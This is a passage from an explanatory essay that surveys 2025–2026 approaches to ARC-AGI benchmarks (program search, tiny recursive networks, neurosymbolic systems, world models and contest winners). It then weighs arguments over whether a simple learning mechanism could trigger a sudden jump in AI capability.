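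A program that rotates the whole grid 180 degrees also fits the examples, because they have nothing outside the middle row. If the test grid has a 4 in the top left corner, reversing each row moves it to the top right, while rotating the grid moves it to the bottom right. Checking programs against the examples removes many wrong rules, but it can't show that a surviving rule is the right one, which is a small-scale version of Goodman's "grue" problem. ARC-AGI allows two attempts, so a sensible system would submit both answers.

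One reason to expect explicit programs to generalise is that a correct one works exactly on a grid of any size. They are also easy to check, because a computer can run them without relying on the model's evaluation of its own output.

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, measured how much search adds. The small open models they tested solved only 1% to 2.25% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when writing one program per puzzle. When the system wrote and repaired about 6,000 programs per puzzle, a model with 7 billion weights beat a single attempt by the much larger GPT-4.1. Training the models on records of their own searches then raised the best score to 52%. But the gains from search shrink quickly, since each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points, and the underlying model's ability limits how high the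 score can go.

Stronger models raised that ceiling. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists two systems from 2025. Jeremy Berman's system wrote its rules in English instead of code and scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Eric Pang's system wrote Python, kept a library of useful pieces from earlier puzzles, and scored 26.0%. Late that year, the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. In February 2026, the system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) scored 72.9% by searching among candidate answers from frontier models, at about $39 per puzzle. The best ordinary model on the leaderboard at the time scored 54.2%.

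That lead lasted only a few months. By June, Claude Fable 5 had passed that score without such software around it. This may be partly because reasoning models now run something like a refinement loop internally. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, and that the written reasoning of such models often includes checking an answer and starting again. They expected companies to build more of these loops into their products.

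On the ARC-AGI-3 games, program search again had a large early lead. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, in which a model decides which parts of the screen are objects, writes the game's rules as a program, and checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far. The model then plans its moves inside the program and revises the program when a prediction fails. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% with the standard harness.

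This overstates the improvement somewhat. When a game scored below 80, Schema replayed it at a stronger setting and kept the better result. It also played the 25 public games, which anyone building a harness can study. Still, the model's weights were the same, so it could evidently have worked out far more about these games than its earlier score suggested.

### Small networks that revise their answers

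The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network with 27 million weights, attracted a lot of attention in mid-2025. Its brain-inspired design combines a part that updates slowly with one that updates quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-1, it scored 32%, better than many language models thousands of times its size.

ARC Prize then tested which parts of the model accounted for its score, and published the analysis on August 15 as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well as the brain-like structure. An outer loop, in which the model takes its own answer as input and refines it, made much more difference. Most of the score also came from training on the solved examples of the test puzzles, while training on other puzzles added little, so HRM's approach largely amounted to test-time training.

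Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), which won that year's first paper prize, kept the loop and removed most of the rest. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, is one network with 7 million weights. It stores a current answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers, and then:

1. It updates the notes several times, using the question, the current answer and the notes themselves.
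2. It updates the answer once, using the notes.
3. It repeats both steps, up to 16 times in all.

In training, the network receives a correction after each round, so it learns to improve a wrong answer. The hope is that a small network has too little room to memorise much but can still carry out long calculations through repetition. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Similar networks have improved slowly since, and some small models without TRM's loop have done as well or better:

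| System | Design | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM (2025) | Recursive, 7 million weights | 45% | 8% |
| STRM (November 2026) | Simplified TRM | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| URM | Recursive, twice as many blocks and longer training | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Vakde's model | Small transformer | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's model (September 2026) | Transformer for grids, 75 million weights | 76% | 17% |

The figures for STRM and URM come from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026). URM's figures are for one attempt per puzzle, so they understate its lead. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a plain network from scratch in an hour and a half on practice puzzles and the solved examples from the test. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) attributes its score to using a network that preserves the grid's layout, training it on many altered copies of the examples, and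 having it predict several cells ahead. It doesn't list recursion as a key technique.

So recursion helps models do a lot with few weights, but it probably isn't the missing mechanism for generalisation. The successful small models all train heavily on ARC puzzles, usually including the solved examples from the test.

Speed is another possible advantage. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a recurrent model with 150 million weights that scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in August, using less than one second of graphics processor time per puzzle. It too had trained on a large collection of ARC-style puzzles.

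Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried TRM on hard sudokus and mazes, and had to train a separate network for each. A version without attention, the part of a transformer that relates distant pieces of the input, solved 87% of the sudokus but none of the mazes. The version with attention solved about 85% of the mazes but did worse on sudoku. This is consistent with the No Free Lunch results, since the built-in bias that helped with one puzzle hurt performance on the other.

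### Combining networks with explicit rules

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as rules and programs that a person can read. Neural networks cope better with messy input, and many researchers want to combine the two. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) express the hope that explicit rules and reusable parts would let a system handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. Rules also narrow down what the network has to learn, so it might need less data.

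*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system built without a neural network to see how far rules could go alone. It uses pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting to generate guesses about what is happening in a puzzle. An evolutionary search then combines and varies small programs, favouring those that compress the examples best. AlexNot keeps a range of programs with different weights rather than a single winner, much as Solomonoff's method does.

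A simple measure of compression adds the length of a program to the length of the corrections it needs. In the small puzzle above, the sliding program got two cells of the second example wrong. Each correction takes about 3.2 bits to name one of nine cells and about 3.3 to name one of ten colours, so the two together take about 13 bits. The sliding program would be the better explanation only if it were at least 13 bits shorter than the program that reverses rows.

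AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set, or 13.33%. That score would have placed about third in the 2025 contest, although the contest used different puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. AlexNot can get through all 240 contest puzzles in under five minutes, which left time to run NVARC's winning system from 2025 as well. Together the two systems scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

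If the two systems succeeded independently, at least one would solve about 34% of puzzles. The combined score is close to that, so they seem to solve largely different ones. The comparison is rough, because the three scores probably come from different sets of puzzles. Case and Danger present the result as a reason to combine the approaches, and don't want the field to return to pure symbolic AI.

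A variant of the program, AlexNot-ODE, recovers known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from a few noisy measurements. This is better evidence of range than there is for most ARC-AGI systems, but people had to adapt the program before it could work on equations.

Other hybrids have generalised well when the new problem is a larger version of the old one. Marra and colleagues mention a system that learned to sort short lists and could then sort longer ones. Others they mention went from short sums to long ones, and from Tower of Hanoi puzzles with few disks to puzzles with more. Ordinary networks often fail at this. But the rules stay the same in all these cases, so they show less about how the systems would handle an unfamiliar rule.

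A hybrid can also satisfy its rules while learning the wrong concepts. Marra and colleagues give the example of a driving system that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. Since both lead to the same action, the network may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. This won't affect its driving until someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people. The water bird classifier failed in much the same way. The other big difficulty is that exact reasoning over many uncertain facts can become impossibly slow.

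Marra and colleagues also count language models that work with proof checkers as hybrids. If they're right, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a hybrid's most important result, though the proof checker, Lean, only checked the argument.

### World models learned from video

LeCun has argued since his paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that predicting text won't produce a good understanding of the physical world. He proposes training networks on video and other sensory data, without human labels, until they can predict what will happen next. An AI with such a network, called a world model, could predict the results of possible actions before taking them.

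Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details such as the movement of each leaf. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, therefore predicts a summary:

1. One network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers.
2. Another network predicts the corresponding list for the hidden part.
3. Training reduces the difference between the prediction and the list that the hidden part actually produces.

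If the first network produced the same list for every video, all the predictions would be perfect, but it would have learned nothing. The designers prevent this with extra measures, such as computing the target list with a slowly updated copy of the network.

To act, the system predicts where many short sequences of actions would lead and picks the one whose predicted result is most like an image of the goal. It carries out the first action in that sequence, observes the result and plans again. This design should generalise because its knowledge of how objects behave is separate from any particular task, so a new goal doesn't require new training.

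LeCun's group at Meta tested the idea in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then control arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up a cup and put it somewhere else in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%.

This is impressive for a robot in an unfamiliar room, with no practice there and no reward signal. But the range of actions is narrow, and people had to provide images of the intermediate steps as well as the final goal. BabyZWM, the network trained on videos from children's head cameras, depended on its researchers in a similar way. We can't tell from either result whether this kind of world model would help with a job that mostly involves using language, planning and dealing with what other people want.

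Schema also has a world model, but a language model writes it as a program during the game. That suits a grid game, whose exact rules fit in a page of code, while the other approach is better for problems like closing a robot's gripper on a soft box, where nobody could write down everything that happens.

### Learning that lasts, and judging progress early

Test-time training ends with a reset, so the system keeps nothing it learned from the puzzles it solved. Continual learning would remove the reset, but its main difficulty is catastrophic interference, in which new training damages old skills.

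A text compressor that Tufa Labs built in 2026 shows that a network can learn as it goes, and how much computation this can take. According to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, the network predicts each piece of the text, compares the prediction with what comes next, and trains on the difference before moving on. The better it predicts, the less information the compressed file has to store. The decompressor repeats the same training, so it rebuilds the same network as it recovers the text.

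The text supplies the right answers here, so no one has to provide solved examples. But two top-of-the-range processors took more than seven days to process the gigabyte, or about 1,600 bytes a second. Twelve other programs used hand-built models to compress the file to a smaller size. The network was also learning about only one encyclopedia, so the result is little evidence of whether it could learn a second kind of task without forgetting the first.

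Researchers are starting to build tests for lasting learning. *Continual-ARC* (2026), for instance, is designed to measure how a system acquires skills over its working lifetime. Until systems do well on such tests, the usual substitute for lasting learning is to have a model write notes and read them later, as the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses allow. Notes work well enough for facts and plans, but probably less well for skills that are hard to put into words.

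A value function, which estimates the chance of success partway through a task, learns by correcting each estimate with later ones. In its simplest form, with no reward until the end,

new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate)

where α sets how fast it learns. Suppose a chess program thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, makes a move, sees the reply and now puts its chances at 40%. With α at 0.1, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position from 60% to 58%. Over many games, information about the final result works its way back to the moves that caused it.

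In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero combined a learned value function with search to reach superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The same method worked for all three, but each game needed its own separately trained network, and a value function trained on Go is no use for chess.

Outside games the record is less encouraging. Cognizant's researchers tried to train something like a value function for ARC-AGI, a network that would score partial answers to guide a search towards the right grid. The network worked less well than they had hoped, and their success came instead from a model they had built only to supply candidate answers.

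The inner sense that guides Sutskever's learner driver is valuable because it works on roads the driver has never seen. Similarly, a machine's value function could help with unfamiliar work only if it could judge situations unlike those it was trained on. That requires good generalisation, which a value function doesn't itself provide.

### How the 2026 contest winners did it

The best score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, entered with the Fields Model initiative, a non-profit project in Austria. Faisal reports that three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. According to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Chen's system used open-source AI to infer each rule from a few examples, and Chen and Simon Frieder, the initiative's founder, have published the method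 and the code.

The contest rules limit how much of the result brute force can explain. Entries have at most 12 hours to attempt 240 hidden puzzles, without internet access, on four graphics cards that are modest by the standards of AI companies. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, can produce about 21 million tokens in that time on this hardware. That is about 62,000 tokens for each of the roughly 340 test grids in the puzzles, enough for one long attempt but not two.

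In January, Chollet and colleagues had written that reaching a high score was by then mainly an engineering problem, while reaching it efficiently still required fundamental science and new ideas. Within the year, four teams reached a high score efficiently, on hardware that anyone can rent. They may have had new ideas, but they also started from much better open models.

Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, said in the summer that better models were a large part of its progress. Its entry at that stage, The Duck, used Qwen 3.6, also with 27 billion weights. According to ARC Prize, The Duck turned each game into a programming exercise. The model received the game's state as Python variables and could view the screen as a picture, as raw numbers or as a set of regions. It reasoned, wrote and ran some code, made a move and looked at the result. When its record became too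 long, the software deleted the oldest messages. The team found that the model performed worse with hand-made tools and better when left to improvise.

Another contest entry, by contrast, suggests that hand-made tools can help a model that identifies objects poorly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that early versions using open models scored between 0.00% and 0.27% and kept restarting games without finding the goal. Adding hand-written software that identifies objects on the screen, along with other refinements, raised the score to 16.53%. The paper says this is 13.7 times the score of The Duck's summer version, which implies a score of about 1.2% for that version. But Tufa Labs, which had favoured a light, general harness at least in the summer, made a larger gain, from that 1.2% to 72.56% by the end of the contest.

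Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first paper prize with a related idea. Their system keeps a complete history of the model's observations and actions, which the model can search with code. This preserves information that The Duck would delete, without making the model reread the whole history before each move.

Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is higher than NVARC's winning score from 2025, with about one fiftieth of the weights. Cognizant's model is almost the same size and scored about 17% on the public evaluation puzzles in September, so size doesn't explain the difference. A network this small can't have learned much about anything except grids. A model can therefore do well on ARC-AGI-2 without broad knowledge, and a good score is poor evidence of broad ability.

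### Has any design carried over to other work?

No specialised system that did well on one test of new problems has gone on to show broad ability elsewhere without someone rebuilding it. The small networks can only produce grids. AlexNot needed a new version for equations. The Duke University harness worked on one ARC-AGI-3 game but failed on another. The Fields Model initiative also has a mathematics AI whose results would have earned a bronze medal on this year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but it is a separate language model.

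The methods behind these designs have carried over to new tasks better than the trained systems have. Test-time training helped with verbal reasoning as well as grid puzzles, recursive networks can learn sudoku or mazes, and AlphaZero's method worked for three board games. Chen and Tufa Labs took the top two places in both 2026 contests, so what they learned from puzzles probably helped with games too. In each case, though, people adapted the method to the new task by choosing the network, supplying solved examples, writing the pattern-matchers or providing pictures of the goal. The ability that Sutskever says is missing would have to let a machine do most of this adaptation itself.

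Poetiq says it has made some progress towards this. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports a critic's objection that the company's approach might work only on ARC-AGI. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was built for general use. A system that builds good solvers for new kinds of problem would be close to Drexler's plan for filling the gaps between services, and a strong answer to the transfer question. High scores on a single benchmark aren't enough to show that Poetiq has built one.

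No specialised design yet has a range of abilities comparable to that of the large general models. GPT-6 Astra can work out most of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and with the same weights it can also write software and answer questions about history. Practice on similar games may explain part of its ARC-AGI-3 score.

Refinement loops are the best candidate for a new idea that did spread. In 2024 and 2025 they were mostly separate software that contestants built around a model. Reasoning models now check and revise their own work in mathematics, programming and science as well as in puzzles. Chollet and colleagues rank this kind of reasoning with the invention of the transformer. But it came from further training of existing language models, so it is hard to count as the separate discovery that proponents of the breakthrough argument expect.

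## Is there one simple mechanism to find, and have such finds caused sudden jumps before?

The breakthrough argument requires both that good generalisation rests on a mechanism simple enough for someone to discover and that the discovery would quickly bring a large improvement. Either could be true without the other. A simple mechanism might take years of engineering to produce large gains, and a sudden jump might come from a complicated invention or just from bigger computers.

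### The argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes made the fullest case for a simple mechanism in forum posts in 2025. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it runs more or less a single learning algorithm, starting from random connections. He argues that the algorithm must be fairly simple because its design has to fit in the genome and human brains evolved from those of our ape ancestors in a short time. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets.

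He concludes that a far better learning algorithm than today's exists, but that nobody has worked out what it is. He thinks language models lack it and companies compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. He guesses that a machine with the brain's algorithm could train from nothing to human level on something like one gaming graphics card. Once such a machine did anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time. He compares this to AlphaZero, the board-game program. Getting such a program from random play to the level of a skilled person is hard, but taking it well past that level needs little extra work.

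The genome is small, but its size limits the mechanism's complexity less than it might seem. A programmer can define a transformer in a few hundred lines of code, and although much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, the rest still has room for a mechanism with thousands of interacting parts. Some of Byrnes's readers objected that the brain looks messier than a language model and is therefore an odd example of simplicity.

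Byrnes also had to explain why nobody had found the algorithm already. He conceded that very profitable technologies rarely wait years for a breakthrough that could have come earlier, but said it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof might be simple but hard to find. The proof found in November 2026 is enormous, though a long formal proof may rest on a short idea. The proof also counts against his claim that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text and so are naturally limited to what people already know. A better algorithm may still exist, since a worse one can achieve a lot with enough computing power.

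Other AI safety researchers argue from the history of science. No part of the human brain evolved for chemistry or physics, they say, but both require forming hypotheses, noticing when something doesn't fit and planning experiments, so a mind that can do one can learn the other. Similarly, a machine that multiplies two-digit and four-digit numbers but not three-digit ones would be harder to build than one that multiplies numbers of any length. The argument is convincing for neighbouring fields, but shared skills don't make the knowledge in each field any quicker to acquire, and a good physicist still needs years to become a good biologist.

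Some forum writers go further and treat general intelligence as all or nothing. In their view, a mind that can build new concepts out of ones it made itself will keep going on its own, while any other mind needs outside feedback, such as trial and error, in every new field. Critics reply that AI research already contains many feedback loops, including AI that helps to build better AI, and that nobody has shown why building concepts on concepts should be a so much stronger one. Current models also don't fit the all-or-nothing view well. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for games it had never seen and used it to plan, which looks like building on its own concepts, but its abilities are still uneven. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked it first overall and in mathematics in September 2026, but not in software engineering.

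### One learning rule or one computation?

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the idea of a single brain algorithm to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who discovered that the cortex has much the same structure throughout. The rival view is that evolution built the brain out of many specialised mechanisms, which learning mostly adjusts.

In *A lightly-edited email conversation*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone separated two claims about the cortex that people often confuse. The cortex might have a common learning rule, so that experience shapes its circuits in similar ways everywhere. Or it might have a common computation, so that every area processes its input in the same way from moment to moment. The second claim is stronger. Artificial networks usually have a common learning rule, which produces a huge number of different computations inside them.

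A uniform structure is better evidence for a common rule than for a common computation. If the cortex has only a common rule, it resembles a language model more than Byrnes allows, because in both a fairly simple procedure produces a great variety of learned skills. The brain's advantage might then come from a better rule or from what the rest of the brain supplies. One of Byrnes's readers, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (structures beneath the cortex), expected the main difference to lie in those deeper areas because language models have nothing like them.

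Byrnes wrote that nobody knew how the cortex works and that dozens of theories contradicted one another. Randall O'Reilly has since proposed another in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026). He says any such theory must describe known brain circuits in detail and approximate a general-purpose learning algorithm already known to scale to human-level intelligence. If the brain does approximate a known algorithm, learning how it works may add less to AI than Byrnes expects.

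### Many tools and a lot of knowledge

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any single mechanism matters much. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, he says that intelligence depends on many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones. He expects intelligence to improve through a great many small changes, as living things and industries do, although academics like to reduce a subject to a few simple principles.

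Both sides can cite language models as evidence. Their architecture can be described in a few pages, as Byrnes's side would expect, but it does nothing useful until it has learned from trillions of words, as Hanson's side would expect.

The forum essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* defines general intelligence as compact if a single method, not assembled from narrower ones, works efficiently on most problems that matter. Otherwise, it is an ensemble of many narrow methods, plus a way to choose among them and combine their results. The essay argues that a new idea is worth much more if general intelligence is compact, because an improvement in one field then carries over to the others.

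Suppose an AI has to improve in 50 fields, and each good idea raises its performance by 10% wherever the idea applies. If every idea applies everywhere, seven ideas nearly double its performance in all 50 fields. If each idea applies to only one field, the same improvement takes 350 ideas. The essay concludes that progress would be much slower in an ensemble world, and that strongly superhuman AI might never repay the cost of building it.

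The essay leans towards the ensemble view for people, mainly because of how they recognise faces. Damage to one area of the brain can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and the reverse occurs rarely. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay argues that a fully general method wouldn't narrow in this way.

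That seems to confuse the learner with what it has learned. A general learning rule trained almost entirely on human faces would also specialise in human faces. The essay itself mentions that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille, which fits well with the idea of a common learning rule.

The two worlds are also less different than they look, because one discovery could have a broad effect even in a world of narrow tools. The essay allows for an ensemble that creates a new narrow tool whenever it meets a new kind of problem, and a better way of creating tools would help in every field at once. How broad the effect would be depends on how much the fields have in common. The results of the transfer experiments fall somewhere between the two worlds, since practice at a number game improved science and coding, but training on other subjects helped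 with logic puzzles far less than direct practice did.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The LessWrong post on abrupt takeoff relied heavily on the contrast between humans and chimpanzees, which have similar brains and separated only a few million years ago. According to the post, a small improvement carried our ancestors over a threshold.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reply, which Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Chimpanzees weren't being selected for technology, science or the ability to pass on knowledge. Simple changes might have made them much better at these things, but an individual chimpanzee would have gained little. Selection pressures can change suddenly when a species or its surroundings change, and an ability that previously mattered little can then improve very fast. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful,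 so they should make each simple improvement as it becomes available. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to grow fairly steadily.

Ngo was only partly persuaded. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. Researchers have overlooked such changes before, largely giving up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Developers may also train for the wrong thing without noticing, because they choose the training tasks but don't design the resulting abilities directly. Sutskever complained about one example, training tasks copied from tests.

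Ngo also described a way for culture to have a real threshold. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the average number of people in a chain of teaching is

1 ÷ (1 − p)

The chain averages 10 people when p is 0.90, 20 when it is 0.95, and 100 when it is 0.99. A slightly better memory could therefore let skills that would have died out last long enough for someone to improve them. Ngo put 40% on the idea that culture isn't much use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human, 45% on Christiano's explanation that evolution didn't select for it directly, and 15% on culture being too complicated for other animals to acquire. A commenter answered that the developers' skill matters less than their aim, because even developers who searched as blindly as evolution would make steady progress if they judged every model by its usefulness.

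Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that culture explains the whole jump. Most of what other animals learn dies with them, and only slow genetic change carries over. Pope supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. If people pass on one ten-thousandth of what they learn, knowledge still builds up about 100,000 times as fast through culture as through evolution. This figure is only illustrative, because it treats one adjustment of a brain as equal to one generation of evolution. But the argument does show how culture could cause a sudden change without any sudden change in individual brains.

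On this account, the human jump happened because evolution had been discarding nearly everything that animals learned. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI, since developers already use most of their computing power to train one large model rather than to search through millions of small ones. He still thinks takeoff could be fast if AI improves AI research or collects its own training data, but he doesn't think evolution is evidence for a fast takeoff. A reader who had shared the intuition in the LessWrong post wrote that this point had probably changed their mind.

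Pope is probably right about training, but models waste more after release, when they lose most of what they learn in each session. A system that kept and pooled what it learned across millions of sessions would have something like culture. The improvement would be smaller than the one culture gave our ancestors, because companies can already train new models on records of old sessions and agents can already read their own notes. Still, this is the closest parallel to the human case, and models would need lasting memory for it rather than better generalisation.

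### How rare are sudden jumps?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* takes a more statistical approach. It measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement. Jumps of more than about ten years are rare in any technology. AI Impacts had confirmed around five and knew of several other likely ones. It then asked whether there was any special reason to expect one in AI:

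| Reason to expect a jump | AI Impacts' reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Humans outdid other apes after little evolution | Evolution wasn't selecting for what people excel at, and groups may matter more than individual brains | Weak, but further research could change this |
| Slightly bigger brains brought large gains | Developers would already be using all the hardware they could | Weak, with the same reservation |
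| AI will improve AI | Feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate | Not convincing so far |
| Intelligence is one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare | Weak |
| One finished system can be copied millions of times | The copies replace programs that are only slightly worse | Rests on a confusion |
| Computers big enough to find and train a system can run huge numbers of it | The same reply applies | Weak |
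| The first version of a new technology may start at a high level | This seldom happens on measures that matter | Unlikely |
| AlphaZero was itself a jump | One case would say little about the rest of AI | Not investigated |

The paper found none of the arguments strong enough to raise the estimated chance of a sudden jump above the low rate for technology in general, though it called the question open. It said the single-algorithm argument would deserve to be taken seriously if intelligence proved unusually simple compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions proved to cause jumps.

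Hanson makes a similar argument in an essay shared in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). He says that very uneven advances are rare, that technologies which improve abilities broadly are rare, and that the combination is rarer still. If one advance in a hundred had each property and the two were unrelated, one in ten thousand would have both. They may well be related, though, because an idea that helps in many fields at once is more likely to look like a jump.

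Hanson also named evidence that would change his mind. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he proposed looking at citations, assuming that researchers cite larger advances more often. If citations were much more concentrated on a few papers in machine learning than in other fields, that would suggest machine learning progresses in unusually big lumps. This is a sensible check, but researchers can also cite a paper because it is convenient, and they can't cite a trade secret, however important it is.

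Ngo had a more basic objection to comparing AI with other technologies. Few fields depend directly on a resource that keeps getting exponentially cheaper, as AI does on computing power. If new ideas mostly save computing power, its steady growth will smooth out the effect of each one. But if they mostly make better use of it, which Ngo thought was increasingly the case in AI, the same idea will cause a bigger jump the later someone finds it.

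### Do networks suddenly start to generalise?

The LessWrong post also cited grokking, or delayed generalisation. In the experiment that made the effect famous, a small network learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. It got the training questions right within about 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on questions it hadn't seen. On the published chart, the improvement on unseen questions looks abrupt.

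A commenter pointed out that the chart's horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each interval covers ten times as many steps as the one before. Generalisation began about 3% of the way through training. In a run of a million steps, that is around step 30,000, which lies three-quarters of the way across the chart. The remaining 970,000 steps fill the last quarter. On an ordinary axis, the improvement would start near the left-hand edge and continue across most of the chart.

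Neel Nanda and colleagues later analysed a network that had grokked addition of this kind and found that it built up the general method gradually, while its memorised answers still hid the progress. Grokking is therefore weak evidence for sudden discoveries inside a network. The experiment in which networks learned ridge regression once their training tasks were varied enough is better evidence for a threshold. But that threshold was in the variety of the training data, and the network's design stayed the same.

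A similar dispute concerns "emergent" abilities, which seem to be absent from small language models and appear quickly in larger ones. Some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets no credit unless every digit is right:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
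| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily, digit by digit, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University argued that many reported jumps arose this way, and showed that some disappeared when they gave partial credit.

However, scoring answers as simply right or wrong is often reasonable, because a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program that almost runs. A steady improvement in skill can therefore make a product suddenly worth buying. This doesn't mean the model acquired a new mechanism at that moment, and someone with a finer measure could have predicted the change.

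ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring has some of the same effect, since a model that doubles its efficiency can quadruple its score. The real improvement in 2026 was still very fast, but it came over several releases from three competing companies. That looks more like rapid development along similar lines than one laboratory's secret discovery.

### AlexNet, the transformer and reasoning models

Three advances are the obvious precedents for a breakthrough:

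| Advance | Computing power for the first demonstration | Time until broad effect | How far the gains spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Two graphics processors | About two years in image recognition, longer elsewhere | To speech, translation and games, with a new network for each |
| Transformer (2017) | 8 to 64 graphics processors | About five years, until ChatGPT | To almost every field that uses language, then to images and proteins |
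| Reasoning models (2024) | Undisclosed, on top of a large pretrained model | Months in mathematics and programming | Unevenly, and most where a computer can check answers |

AlexNet looks most like a sudden jump. In the yearly ImageNet competition, the winning program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and then to 16.4% with AlexNet in 2012. At the earlier pace, that last step would have taken about four years. That is a large jump but well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and the estimate is uncertain because it relies on a single earlier year of progress. LeCun had already trained networks of this general type in the 1980s, and much of AlexNet's improvement came from a larger dataset and faster processors. Over the next two years, the error rate fell by about five percentage points a year, roughly double the rate before AlexNet.

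The transformer's effect was slower and eventually much larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating from these results gives an advantage of about 77 times for a large training run in 2017 and about 352 times for an early-style transformer by 2023.

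That one change, together with a better balance between model size and amount of text, accounts for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The other changes they tested together improved efficiency less than tenfold. Their own networks had at most 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. If the figures are even roughly right, one idea produced most of the gains, and Hanson's picture of many small improvements doesn't fit this part of AI history.

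The new design's advantage came gradually because it grew with the size of the computers. If companies had made no further discoveries after 2017 and had only bought more processors, their lead over the old design would still have grown every year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this pattern as weak evidence that past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to future ones.

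Byrnes draws a bolder conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have made the transformer perhaps ten times more efficient. This suggests to him that once researchers have the right approach, they soon get close to the best it can do. If so, a new approach wouldn't need a long series of refinements, and takeoff could be sudden. He calls this weak evidence and says he has never trained a language model.

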